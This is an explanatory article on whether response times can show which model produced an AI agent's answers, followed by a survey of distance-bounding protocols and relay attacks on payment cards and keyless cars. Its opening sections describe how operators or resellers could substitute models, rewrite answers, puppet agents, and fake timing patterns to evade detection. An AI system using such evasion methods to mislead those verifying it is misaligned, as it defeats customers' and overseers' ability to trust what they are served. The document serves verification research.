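# Using response times to check which system produced an AI agent's answer

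## What a response time can and cannot reveal about an AI agent

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, a system that produces text in reply to text. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a model plus a set of tools it may call, such as a search engine or a feed of share prices. The program runs the model in a loop. On each pass, the model takes in the record of the task so far and produces some text, which may include a call to a tool. The program then adds the tool's result to the record for the next pass. Most customers use an agent over a network and never see the machine it runs on, but they can note when its text arrives. Researchers have tried to use that arrival time as evidence of what produced the text.

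A customer might pay a monthly fee for a research agent that the operator, the company running it, advertises as using a particular large model. The customer asks for a comparison of two suppliers' contracts. The first words appear after a second and a half, the rest follows over the next few seconds, and the comparison is good. In this field, the customer is called the verifier, the party that asks the question and times the answer, and the agent is called the prover, the party being tested. Asking the agent which model it runs on would not help much. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, leave such questions out of their tests because an operator can easily fake the reply by giving the model hidden instructions.

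### Three suspicions

The customer might suspect a relay, in which the agent passed the question to another system and returned that system's answer as its own. If the other system is a different model from the advertised one, this is model substitution, and the obvious motive is to save money. The operator is the natural suspect but may not be responsible. Grigor and colleagues observe that many agents do only light coordinating work on the operator's own machine and send the real questions to a model company's servers. Some of that traffic goes through a reseller, a service that sells access to other companies' models. The reseller can swap the model, or rewrite the answer on its way back, without any deception by the operator or the model company. *When Alignment Isn't Enough* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the rewriting case.

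A different worry is hidden computation, which is work that a dishonest operator runs on the system without disclosing it to the verifier. For example, the named model may answer the question properly while the same processors also train another model or serve an undisclosed client. The customer cannot detect this by reading the answer more closely, because the answer is genuine. Response times help only if the hidden work takes processor time or memory away from the answer.

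In puppeting, a human directs the agent's individual outputs and the operator presents them as the agent's own. This too is deception by the operator. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and there are similar doubts about the posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

What a verifier can learn from response times depends on who is cheating. An outsider sits between two parties who both want to catch it, and they can share a secret key or record what clean traffic looks like. When the operator cheats, the verifier has no honest partner. Grigor and colleagues treat the operator as their main adversary and assume that it can observe, delay and reorder the agent's outputs before anyone else receives them. Such an operator can always make an answer arrive later, but making it arrive earlier is much harder, and most of what a verifier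 can safely conclude from response times depends on that difference.

### The parts of a response time

The round-trip time is the time from sending a message to receiving the reply. For an agent, it includes the time spent sending the message to the server, waiting in the queue, processing the prompt, generating the answer, calling any tools, and sending the reply back.

Language models handle text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or part of a long one. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, describe two stages in the work. During prefill the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token. During decode it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it. A customer who watches the text stream in can therefore take two kinds of reading. The time to first token mostly reflects queueing and prefill, so it grows with the length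 of the prompt. The inter-token time, the interval between two successive pieces of text, mostly reflects how fast the model decodes. For a reply of N tokens,

total time = time to first token + (inter-token time 2 + … + inter-token time N).

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) reports a live test of 30 streaming requests to a model identified as gpt-5.5. The median time to the first byte was about 1.3 seconds and the median time to completion was about 3.3 seconds, which leaves about two seconds for everything after the first token. If a reply with these timings had 101 tokens, the average time between tokens would be about 20 milliseconds.

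An agent that uses tools calls the model several times. Each call adds its own queue, prefill and decode time, and each tool adds the time it takes to run. If the operator shows only the finished answer, the customer can measure only the total time and cannot separate it into these parts.

Response times also vary when nobody is cheating. Delay changes from one message to the next, which is called jitter, and a language model also takes longer on some prompts because they require more work. Lin and colleagues timed OpenAI's gpt-4o through its official service and found that replies took 0.77 to 6.33 seconds on a set of geography questions and 2.67 to 121.84 seconds on a set of mathematics problems. (These times include failed attempts and retries, which may account for some of the longest.) Caching widens the range further. Servers often store the intermediate results for the opening of a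 prompt and reuse them when another request begins the same way. Yan and Zhang report that this can cut the delay by up to 73%, so the same model could answer in roughly a quarter of its usual time because somebody else had sent a prompt with the same opening a minute earlier.

### Setting an upper limit

A verifier can set a time bound, the longest response time it accepts. If a correct reply to a fresh question arrives within the bound, nothing that needed longer could have produced it. Distance-bounding protocols use the same idea, and *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) describes them as a way to protect contactless cards and car keys against relay attacks.

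Only a short response time is evidence of which system produced an answer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes this point about the location of rented processors. A host can add delay but cannot shorten a signal's travel time, so a short round trip from a known landmark shows that the machine is nearby. A long round trip does not establish where the machine is, since the host may have waited.

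A bound on response time misses a relay when the relay's added delay fits within the bound's slack, the gap between the bound and the fastest possible honest reply. With language models, the delay fits very easily. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance* measured the extra steps in its own forwarding service. At the 95th percentile, checking the server's credentials took 4.8 milliseconds and setting up encryption took 4.0 milliseconds, each once per session. Together, these steps took less than 1% of the 1.3-second wait for the first byte.

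Substitution is a worse problem, because the substitute may be faster than the model it replaces. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, gave the same 100 reading-comprehension questions to eight current models. Median response times ranged from 1.4 seconds for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash to 6.1 seconds for Qwen3.8-Flash. Any time limit long enough for a typical reply from the Qwen model would leave the MiniMax model more than four and a half seconds to spare, so no upper limit would let a customer who paid for the slower model detect the swap.

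The method does far better against an unaided human. The texts in Xu and Li's test had a median length of about 820 words, which takes a person over three minutes to read at 250 words a minute. *aCAPTCHA* (2026), a test meant to admit AI agents and keep out humans and simple scripts, uses the same difference in speed. But a fast correct answer shows only that some model helped produce that answer. Xu and Li point out that a client can use a model to pass the challenge and ordinary scripts for everything afterwards, and a human controlling the client could do much the same.

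### Matching a timing fingerprint

A verifier can also use response times statistically, by recording the timing patterns of known systems and checking which of them a new set of timings resembles. This fingerprinting can detect a reply that came too quickly, which an upper limit on response time cannot. However, it needs a trustworthy baseline and gives only a probability.

Luo and colleagues built a detector of this kind to catch the dishonest reseller that rewrites answers. They estimated the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the response time from clean traffic, and scored each new reply by its distance from that mean. They combined the scores over a whole session because one late reply is weak evidence. They report AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen tampered session above a randomly chosen clean one; random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.761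 over five turns of conversation, 0.843 over ten, 0.906 over twenty and 0.964 over fifty.

Those figures are respectable, but the tampering was slow, adding a median of 5.9 seconds when it occurred. Even so, at 74% of conversation stages the added delay was no larger than the normal variation in response time among honest replies. A reseller that only forwarded questions to another model would change response times much less, if at all.

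A prover can also fake a timing pattern. Yan and Zhang did something similar to stop snoopers from learning about other customers' prompts through the cache. Their software delays the entire stream of tokens in a fast reply by a constant amount, so that it looks like a reply computed from scratch. In their tests across three sizes of model, statistical methods that examined the whole stream did no better than chance at telling the two apart. They write that the client "observes latency, not computation". Xu and Li studied the timing of requests instead of replies, and called it unreliable because it is easy to alter. They reached this view even though the median gap between requests on a test shopping site was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 for humans and 0.4 for conventional bots. Lin and colleagues treat latency only as a "supporting signal", and list server load, routing and network conditions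 among the innocent causes of odd timings.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Any response-time cut-off produces two kinds of error: false acceptances, where a cheating prover passes, and false rejections, where an honest prover is accused of cheating. Moving the cut-off to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

*simTPM* (2019) describes a design that puts a phone's security module on its SIM card. The module has to check that it is communicating with the phone it sits in and not with a distant machine. The fastest honest reply measured took 563 microseconds (millionths of a second). Two possible time bounds compare as follows.

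| Time bound | Honest replies accepted | Honest replies rejected | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 721 µs | 83% | 17% | 158 µs |
| 649 µs | 52% | 48% | 86 µs |

Tightening the bound by 72 microseconds nearly halves the time available for a relay, but it also rejects almost half of honest replies. The usual remedy is to repeat the question and require only a certain fraction of replies to arrive in time. If replies are independent and at least seven out of ten must be on time, an honest phone passes about 93% of the time under the looser bound and about 21% under the tighter one. Some relays would still be accepted, and *simTPM* estimates that a relay over an Ethernet link of about 49 megabits per second would already succeed 0.1% of the time.

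The trade-off is much less favourable for an agent. A bound that accepted every official gpt-4o reply to Lin and colleagues' geography questions would have to be 6.33 seconds. That is 5.56 seconds longer than the fastest reply, which leaves about 35,000 times as much slack as the SIM card's looser bound.

The meaning of a failed test also depends on how many agents are dishonest. Suppose a timing test catches 90% of dishonest agents and wrongly rejects 5% of honest ones, and that 10 agents in every 1,000 are dishonest. The test would catch 9 dishonest agents and wrongly reject about 50 honest ones. A customer who cancelled a contract after one failed test would be wrong roughly five times out of six.

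### The missing protocol

In a distance-bounding protocol for models, a timely reply would prove that the named model, and no other, had answered. Searches of the research literature in December 2026 found no published protocol of this kind.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* describes a related method that combines a distance bound with a physical fingerprint of the hardware, but it establishes where a rented processor is, regardless of which model runs on it. *PathMark* (2026) lets a model's owner plant a hidden trigger that slows the model by 8% to 19.1%, depending on how many layers carry the mark. This method does use timing to test identity, but it is exploratory and compares speeds statistically instead of enforcing a bound.

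Most methods for identifying which model is answering examine the text of its answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reviews several, including one that uses eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. It also cites a finding that software-only tests are unreliable against subtle substitutions. *AgentProv* (2026) states that all existing audits judge a model's identity from its text, which is nearly true, although Lin and colleagues also recorded latency. Better statistics would not be enough, because an operator could serve the right model during the test and another one afterwards. *Trust from afar*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, concludes that no statistical test can rule this out on its own.

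The gap probably has a physical reason. Distance bounding works because no signal travels faster than light, whoever sends it. No comparable limit sets a minimum time for a particular model to answer a question, and better hardware or a warm cache can shorten the time at any moment. Evidence about timing and agents therefore comes from separate cases, most of them designed to check something other than which model answered.

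## Distance-bounding protocols and what they prove

*Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (Bengio, Brassard and colleagues, 1991) uses what cryptographers call the chess grandmaster problem to explain how a swindler can pass an identity check without knowing any of the answers. A novice plays two grandmasters at the same time in separate rooms, taking black against the first and white against the second. When the first grandmaster moves, the novice plays the same move in the second room, waits for the reply, and carries it back. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so the novice either wins one game and loses the other or draws both.

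Cryptographers invented distance-bounding protocols to defeat this trick. The protocols' proofs show exactly what timing can establish about a remote party, and under what assumptions.

### Mafia fraud

The identity check in dispute was a protocol by the cryptographers Fiat and Shamir. It lets a person prove that he knows a secret number without revealing it. In each round the verifier sends a random bit, and the correct response depends on both the bit and the secret. An impostor has an even chance of passing each round, so he has almost no chance of passing thirty. The verifier learns nothing that would help it impersonate the prover later. Shamir told the New York Times that he could go to a Mafia-owned store "a million successive times" and the owners still could not impersonate him.

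In 1987 Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, pointed out that the owners would not have to learn anything. In their example, a customer is paying at a restaurant owned by a gang while a gang member is choosing a diamond at a jeweller's. The gang relays the jeweller's challenges by secret radio link to the restaurant, where its equipment puts them to the customer, and then relays the customer's responses back. The jeweller has checked the customer's identity but believes it belongs to the man in front of him. Desmedt and colleagues called this the mafia fraud, after Shamir's remark.

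The gang relays the messages without breaking the cryptography. It has to do this live because the responses are useless once the exchange is over. Two-way identification does not prevent the attack because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the gang can forward those extra messages too. They proposed that the verifier put the customer's card in a box that, once closed, acts as a Faraday cage and blocks radio until the test ends. That could work in a shop, but a verifier who cannot enclose the prover has to look for some other trace of the relay, and the obvious one is the delay it adds.

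### Brands and Chaum's protocol

Brands and Chaum presented the first distance-bounding protocol at the Eurocrypt conference in 1993 and published it in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1994). *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) describes two variants, and the one for a prover the verifier does not trust has three stages.

1. **Commitment.** The prover picks n random bits, M₁ to Mₙ, and sends the verifier a commitment to them, such as a secure hash. The hash is a short digest. The verifier cannot work out the bits from it, but can later check that the prover has not changed them.
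2. **Rapid exchange.** The verifier sends one random bit, Cᵢ. The prover immediately returns Rᵢ = Cᵢ ⊕ Mᵢ, which is 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. The verifier times the round trip. They do this n times.
3. **Signature.** The prover reveals M and signs the full list of challenges and replies. The verifier checks the commitment, the replies, the signature and the times.

The rapid exchange uses single bits so that the prover has almost nothing to compute. The commitment guards against a prover who is too far away and sends a random reply early. Without it, that prover could choose Mᵢ after the challenge arrived to make the early reply correct. The signature guards against a relay that questions the real prover in advance, using guessed challenges. The real prover signs the list of challenges it received, which differs from the verifier's list if even one guess was wrong.

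To answer in time, a prover outside the permitted distance must send its reply before the challenge reaches it. Since Mᵢ is fixed, the correct reply is 0 for one value of the challenge and 1 for the other, so the prover is right half the time. A relay without the signing key has to guess either the challenge or the reply, and is also right half the time. In both cases, the chance of passing all n independent rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1 in 4,294,967,296 when n = 32.

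### Hancke and Kuhn's protocol

Hancke and Kuhn designed their protocol for contactless cards, which draw power from the reader and compute slowly. A cryptographic calculation might take such a card several milliseconds, but the protocol can tolerate only tens of nanoseconds of variation in the reply delay. They therefore moved all the calculation ahead of the timed part and dropped the final signature.

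1. The verifier sends a nonce, a number that it will never use again for this purpose.
2. The verifier and the card each feed the nonce and a secret key that they share into the same pseudorandom function. The output is 2n bits, which they split into two rows of n.
3. After an agreed number of clock cycles, the verifier sends n random challenge bits one at a time. If the challenge is 0 the card returns the next bit of the first row, and if it is 1 the next bit of the second row. It discards the bit that it did not use.
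4. The verifier has the same two rows. It accepts if every reply is correct and arrives in time.

Hancke and Kuhn illustrate this with eight rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second row | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Challenge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

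A relay can still question the card early with a guessed challenge. Half the time the guess is right, and the relay then holds the correct reply before the verifier asks for it. The other half of the time the card has thrown away the bit that the relay needed. The relay has to guess that bit, and is right in half of those cases. Its chance per round is therefore

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4.

The protocol has no final signature to expose the wrong guesses. A dishonest card that is too far away can reach the same figure using a different method. It knows both rows, which agree in half the rounds on average (in the example, only in rounds 4 and 7). In those rounds it can safely reply before the challenge arrives, and in the rest it guesses.

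The cheat's chance of passing all n rounds is (3/4)ⁿ. For n = 32 this is about 1 in 9,955, so a cheat is about 430,000 times more likely to succeed against the simpler card than under Brands and Chaum's protocol. Increasing the number of rounds to 78 makes up the difference, bringing the chance below 1 in 4.3 billion. Hancke and Kuhn suggest using between 80 and 256 rounds.

Allowing for errors also weakens the check. In a poster on the protocol, Hancke and Kuhn stress that it tolerates wrong bits, as it must over a fast radio link. But if the verifier accepts 30 correct replies out of 32, the cheat's chance of passing rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 150.

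Another weakness is that the card gets its clock from the reader, so an attacker may be able to control it. An attacker who could run the card at twice its normal speed might fit in two sessions and collect both rows. Hancke and Kuhn assume a simple filter that detects such a large change in speed. Where that is impractical, the card can contribute its own nonce so that no two sessions share rows. *An optimal distance bounding protocol based on pre computation* gives the general reason for keeping the timed work tiny: if processing takes long, an attacker can gain time by speeding up the device.

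### The acceptance rule

Both protocols need a time bound. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* gives it as

t = 2d/c + t_max.

Here t is the time bound, d is the greatest distance at which the verifier will accept the prover, and c is the speed of light, about 30 centimetres per nanosecond. The factor of 2 is there because the signal has to go out and come back. t_max is the time the prover needs to process a challenge and send its reply.

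Suppose a door should open only to a card within 3 metres. A signal takes 20 nanoseconds to travel that distance and back, so if the card needs 5 nanoseconds to reply, the door should accept only replies that arrive within 25 nanoseconds.

Each extra nanosecond of round-trip time lets the signal travel another 30 centimetres, so the prover can be 15 centimetres further away. An extra microsecond allows 150 metres, and an extra millisecond 150 kilometres. If the verifier allows a millisecond for processing that a cheat does not need, the cheat can use that time to relay the challenge to the real card in another city.

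Bogner, Abidin and colleagues (2026), in *Security Framework for Quantum Distance-Bounding*, state that if a message originates entirely outside the permitted radius and still arrives on time, its content cannot depend on the challenge. In the example of the 3-metre door, with a processing time of zero, the challenge takes 100 nanoseconds to reach a prover 30 metres away. The reply takes just as long to return, so a reply that arrives 20 nanoseconds after the verifier sends the challenge must have left 80 nanoseconds before the challenge was sent. The prover can only have guessed, and the rest of the proof calculates how often guesses succeed.

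This reasoning requires the timed signal to be the fastest one available. Hancke and Kuhn rule out ultrasound because an attacker can always link two devices by radio, which is about a million times faster. They also describe Echo, a system in which the prover sent the verifier's challenge back by ultrasound. Any device near the verifier could do that, because the reply required no secret.

The channel must also allow precise timing. An ordinary contactless card has a data bandwidth of about 300 kilohertz, which limits distance resolution to roughly a kilometre. Hancke and Kuhn therefore proposed sending very short pulses over a much wider band. They considered timing in application software hopeless for this purpose, because error correction, collision avoidance and retransmission blur the arrival times before the data reaches the software.

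### What the proofs cover

Researchers judge these protocols against three frauds.

In a distance fraud, a dishonest prover acts alone and pretends to be closer than it is. In a mafia fraud, the prover is honest but too far away, and outsiders relay messages between it and the verifier. In a terrorist fraud, a distant prover knowingly helps an accomplice who is close to the verifier. In Bengio and colleagues' example of terrorist fraud, a citizen at home answers a customs officer's challenges by radio so that someone else can enter the country under the citizen's name.

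| Fraud | Who cheats | Brands and Chaum | Hancke and Kuhn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | The prover, alone | At most (1/2)ⁿ | At most (3/4)ⁿ |
| Mafia | Outsiders | At most (1/2)ⁿ | At most (3/4)ⁿ |
| Terrorist | The prover and a helper | No protection | No protection |

The figures assume that the cryptography holds and that the verifier accepts no wrong replies. The last row reflects a known limitation. Hancke and Kuhn say that they assume the prover has no accomplice near the verifier, and that neither variant of Brands and Chaum's protocol stops one. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the prover can work out both rows of bits before the timed part begins and pass them to the accomplice, who can then answer every challenge correctly and instantly without learning the secret key.

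The definition requires the key to stay secret. *Secure Distance Bounding Verification using Physical-Channel Properties* (Ahmadi and Safavi-Naini, 2013) specifies that the accomplice does not have the prover's key. Bogner and colleagues require that the prover's help be non-transferable, meaning that it gets the accomplice through the current session but is useless in later ones. Without some such condition, a prover could give the key away, and no protocol could distinguish the new holder from the old.

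The usual defence exploits that condition by tying the fast replies so closely to the long-term key that anyone with enough information to produce them can also recover the key. The prover then cannot cheat without permanently giving away its identity. Another defence seals the key inside tamper-resistant hardware, so that the prover cannot read out anything worth passing on. Bogner and colleagues describe the known countermeasures as demanding in hardware or bandwidth, especially for cheap devices.

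Distance bounding is weaker without timing. Ahmadi and Safavi-Naini tried to bound distance by how a radio signal fades and picks up noise, rather than by timing. They could stop distance fraud, and mafia fraud as well, once the two sides authenticated their messages. Terrorist fraud defeated the method in principle, because a well-placed helper can clean up the signal and forward it in both directions without the verifier noticing. They could prevent it only by assuming that the helper could not capture everything the verifier sent.

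Bogner and colleagues leave out of their framework a fourth type of fraud, distance hijacking, in which a distant, dishonest prover exploits an honest device near the verifier.

### When the provers work together

A verifier might hope to rely on a prover's position alone, without secret keys. For instance, a pizza company might want to know that an order comes from the delivery address. In 2009, Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* that no protocol can securely verify position this way against colluding provers, however many verifiers surround the address.

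In the proof, the colluders stand around the claimed position, one on the straight line between it and each verifier. Each colluder hears its verifier's messages slightly before an honest prover would, shares them with the others, and has a shorter distance to send its reply. If every colluder stands 300 metres from the claimed position, each saves one microsecond in receiving a message and another in replying. The colluders are at most 600 metres apart, which a signal covers in two microseconds. The time saved is always enough for them to share the messages, so every verifier receives the right reply at the right moment although nobody is at the claimed position.

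The attack needs no more colluders than there are verifiers. It does not depend on computing power, so it works even if the colluders cannot break codes.

The theorem does not rule out Brands and Chaum's protocol or Hancke and Kuhn's, because their verifiers check for a secret as well as a response time. It rules out relying on timing alone when the colluders are able and willing to share everything they have. Chandran and colleagues mention one way around this, which is to give every prover tamper-proof hardware that nobody can clone. They develop a different one, in which the verifiers broadcast random data faster than the colluders can store it. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) finds that setting "relatively hard to justify in practice" and asks whether quantum messages would do better. They do not if the colluders share enough pairs of entangled particles beforehand, because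 measurements of these particles are correlated in ways that ordinary data cannot reproduce.

### Recent formal work

*Analysis of Security Protocols with Security Properties Based on Distance* (Gil Pons, 2024) extends distance bounding to protocols by which a small device proves that it has erased its memory, and with it any malware. Earlier designs assumed that the device was isolated during the test, much as the Faraday cage isolates the card. Gil Pons replaces isolation with a time bound and proves security against an attacker who can interfere, but only from far away. Gil Pons also gives a protocol that, like Hancke and Kuhn's, reads its replies from a table prepared in advance, and proves that it is close to the best possible of its type against distance fraud and mafia fraud.

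Bogner and colleagues study quantum versions of distance bounding, in which the timed messages are single quantum particles instead of ordinary bits. An attacker cannot copy an unknown quantum state, so relaying the messages should be harder. They built a general framework that formally defines the three frauds, and applied it to a protocol that Abidin published in 2019. On an ideal channel without noise, bringing the cheat's chance of success below 2⁻⁸⁰ (about one in a million billion billion) takes the following numbers of rounds.

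| | Chance per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hancke and Kuhn, distance or mafia fraud | 3/4 | 193 |
| Abidin's quantum protocol, distance fraud | 1/2 | 80 |
| Abidin's quantum protocol, mafia fraud | 7/8 | 416 |

The quantum protocol is better against a lone prover and much worse against a relay. Abidin originally put a relay's chance at 3/4 per round. In 2022 Verschoor found a stronger attack that succeeds in 7/8 of rounds, and nobody has shown that it is the strongest possible, so 416 rounds may be too few. The protocol gives no protection against terrorist fraud, because a distant prover can send its settings for the session to the helper, who then passes every round on a noiseless channel.

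### The assumptions applied to a language model

Processing time is the most obvious difficulty. The timed part of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol is a lookup in a two-bit memory. Under the acceptance rule, the 5.56-second spread in gpt-4o's reply times to geography questions corresponds to about 830,000 kilometres. Even a single token generated in 20 milliseconds would correspond to 3,000 kilometres.

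Measuring the honest model more carefully would not solve this, because the rule depends on how fast a cheat's equipment can run. Ahmadi and Safavi-Naini observe that a verifier in a hostile setting cannot estimate an adversary's processing time well. Card designers keep the problem small by timing a computation so short that a cheat gains almost nothing by speeding it up, which is impossible with a language model.

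Hancke and Kuhn moved the slow computation out of the timed part of their protocol. This is harmless with a card, because the verifier only wants to know whether the holder of the key is near. A designer checking an AI agent can't do the same, because the slow computation is what the customer needs to verify. If an operator's server ran the fast exchange of bits perfectly, the customer would learn that a machine with the operator's key was close by, but not which model wrote the answers.

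The protocols also require the verifier to know the one correct reply to each challenge. Hancke and Kuhn's verifier computes the same two rows as the card. A customer rarely has a copy of the advertised model, and an ordinary question has many acceptable answers. This undermines the use of repeated rounds, which works only because a cheat has a substantial chance of failing each one. A substitute model that gave an acceptable answer 99% of the time would get through 32 questions about 72% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a cheat facing 32 rounds of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol.

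Distance-bounding protocols also rely on the prover holding a secret. An operator can use a signing key as that secret, but it can sign an answer from any source. Bengio and colleagues quote the cryptographer Simmons's remark that an identification system which ignores a person's physical description "is identifying the key rather than the individual". A signed answer from an agent likewise identifies the key rather than the system that produced the answer. Using the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as the secret doesn't solve the problem. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and the owner of a closed one typically sells answers to whoever pays, so an operator can buy those answers and relay them.

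An operator who passes questions on therefore looks much more like the prover in a terrorist fraud than like the diner in the restaurant, who doesn't know that anyone is using his card. The operator arranges the relay and profits from it, so the proofs against mafia fraud do not apply.

The comparison with terrorist fraud is imperfect, and the difference makes the customer's position worse. In a terrorist fraud, the key holder is far away and needs a helper near the verifier. A dishonest operator can hold the key near the customer while a model on another continent produces the answer. A distance-bounding protocol should accept this operator because it really is nearby, but that doesn't show which model produced the answer. The operator also never has to share its key, since it sends the remote model only the question. The standard defence, which forces a cheating prover to give its helper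 the means to impersonate it, therefore doesn't work here.

The classic picture does fit the case where a bogus service passes customers' questions to a genuine agent whose operator knows nothing about it, as could happen. Like the diner, the operator is honest and has every reason to protect its key and cooperate with a verifier. The remaining problem is that the timing leaves several seconds of slack, and relays against payment cards and car keys have succeeded with far less.

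## Relay attacks on payment cards and car keys

Twenty years after Desmedt and colleagues described the mafia fraud, banks were still issuing cards vulnerable to it. In *Keep your enemies close*, Drimer and Murdoch (2007) blame this partly on designers who thought a relay would be too difficult and expensive for criminals to build. They tested that belief on Chip & PIN, the British version of the EMV standard for bank cards, and other researchers later tested it on car keys.

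### A relayed card payment

Drimer and Murdoch built the two devices needed for the restaurant fraud, a counterfeit terminal for the diner and a counterfeit card for the accomplice in the shop. The PIN did not prevent the fraud, because the diner typed it into the counterfeit terminal and the accomplice entered it in the shop. They tested the devices on a live terminal, with the consent of a merchant and a cardholder, and the payment went through.

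The relay's delay caused no difficulty because EMV lets a card ask for more time and terminals allow long gaps between a command and its reply. In one test, Drimer and Murdoch used a handheld card reader made for online banking and added a further three seconds of delay, and transactions still completed reliably. A signal moving at the speed of light could travel 450,000 kilometres and back in three seconds, so in theory the real card could have been further away than the Moon.

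Drimer and Murdoch thought a shorter time limit would not be enough to stop relay attacks. Most of the exchange between card and terminal is predictable, so an attacker can collect the card's replies beforehand. Only the commands that ask the card to authorise the payment contain a fresh random number. The card's calculation for these commands can take about 100 milliseconds, so an attacker who ran the card 1% faster would save a millisecond, which is enough for a signal to travel 150 kilometres and back. They still favoured a tighter limit, because criminals with slow equipment would have to redesign it.

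Drimer and Murdoch's defence was a wired version of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol with 64 rounds, which gives an attacker using a relay about a 1 in 100 million chance of guessing enough replies to pass. In the prototype, the terminal could read a reply sent over 30 centimetres of wire if it checked after 20 nanoseconds, but not after 15. They calculated that an attacker who used every trick they had considered would have to be within about 6 metres. This was a laboratory result, with the card and terminal circuits on the same chip, but the card needed very little extra circuitry.

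### Keyless cars

A keyless car opens and starts when its key is nearby, even in the driver's pocket. The car sends a challenge on a low-frequency signal that the key can pick up only within a metre or two. The key replies by ordinary radio, which carries up to 100 metres. A correct reply therefore suggests the key is close, but only if nobody has extended the range of the car's signal.

Francillon, Danev and Capkun (2011), in *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars*, relayed the car's signal to its key by cable and by radio. They passed on the raw signal without decoding it, so the strength of the encryption made no difference. The relay worked on all ten models they tested, which came from eight manufacturers and included one add-on system tested only in the laboratory. The longest cable was 60 metres, and some keys responded from up to 8 metres beyond the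 end of the relay. A thief would need the relay only briefly, because none of the cars shut off a running engine when the key was out of range.

Over 30 metres, the radio relay delayed the car's challenge by about 120 nanoseconds, and the key's reply takes about another 100 nanoseconds to travel back. Francillon and colleagues compared keys' response times without a relay to the extra delay each car would accept. The table gives the response time, its spread and the accepted delay, in microseconds, for the eight models with all three measurements. The spread is the difference between the fastest and slowest of ten replies without a relay.

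| Model | Average honest reply (µs) | Spread of honest replies (µs) | Extra delay accepted (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,002 | 11 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2,177 | 12 | 35 |
| 1 | 1,782 | 21 | 500 |
| 7 | 1,777 | 25 | 620 |
| 2 | 11,376 | 47 | 5,000 |
| 8 | 437 | 162 | 620 |
| 6 | 23,582 | 413 | 10,000–20,000 |
| 9 | 1,148 | 436 | 2,000 |

Even the steadiest key's response time varied by 11 microseconds, about 50 times the relay's total delay of 0.22 microseconds. No time limit could have reliably separated relayed replies from direct ones with these keys.

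The manufacturers had also left a wide margin, presumably so that owners would not be locked out. Francillon and colleagues say the accepted delay was 20 to 50 times the spread for all models except one, but their own figures range from about 3 times for Model 10 to more than 100 times for Model 2. Model 10 accepted by far the shortest delay, 35 microseconds, but a signal could still travel 5 kilometres and back in that time.

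### Phones as car keys

By 2022 some cars accepted a phone as the key over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. Tesla's Model 3 estimated the phone's distance from its signal strength and the time it took to answer a cryptographic challenge. Khan (2022), in *Technical Advisory*, reports that the security company NCC Group defeated both checks. Its testers could unlock and operate a car in the garage while the phone was about 25 metres away, on the top floor at the far end of the house.

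NCC Group's relay added as little as 8 milliseconds. The phone and car typically communicate at intervals of 30 milliseconds or more, so this delay falls within the normal variation. The attack still worked when the testers added a further 80 milliseconds, which is long enough for a signal to travel 12,000 kilometres and back at the speed of light. Real networks are slower, but Khan thought the margin was enough for a relay over the internet, although NCC Group did not try one.

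The team later repeated the test on a 2021 Model Y, according to TechRadar's *Hackers can steal your Tesla via Bluetooth*. Fernick (2022), in a more general *Technical Advisory*, extends the warning to any product that treats a Bluetooth Low Energy connection as proof that a device is nearby, even if the link is encrypted. Such products include door locks. iTnews' *BLE 'relay attack' bad news for Tesla, digital locks* notes that measuring delay was their standard protection against relays.

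Tesla told NCC Group that relay attacks were a known limitation of the system. Khan recommends that drivers set a PIN and that future cars measure a radio signal's time of flight using ultra-wideband, the kind of short-pulse radio that Hancke and Kuhn proposed for cards.

### Fraud with contactless cards

When Drimer and Murdoch published their attack, the British payments association said it knew of no criminal use of relays against Chip & PIN. Drimer and Murdoch thought criminals had easier methods and would turn to relays as banks blocked them. Criminals now use relays against contactless cards, and they no longer need a counterfeit terminal because the victim's own phone can read the card.

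The Dutch police press release *Twee verdachten aangehouden in onderzoek naar nieuwe vorm van bankhelpdeskfraude* (Politie, 2026) describes one such gang. Victims received a call in which an AI-generated voice warned of suspicious activity on their account. A person posing as a bank employee then persuaded them to install an app and hold their bank card against the phone, supposedly to block the card. The app forwarded the data from the card's chip to another phone, which an accomplice was holding at a cash machine.

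Dutch police arrested two men on 6 October 2026 over a fraud that Arghire (2026), in *Dutch Police Arrest Two Over NFC Relay Attacks*, classes as a relay over NFC (near-field communication), the short-range radio that contactless cards use. The gang took about €380,000 from some 170 people, or roughly €2,200 each, in the three weeks that investigators could observe its servers.

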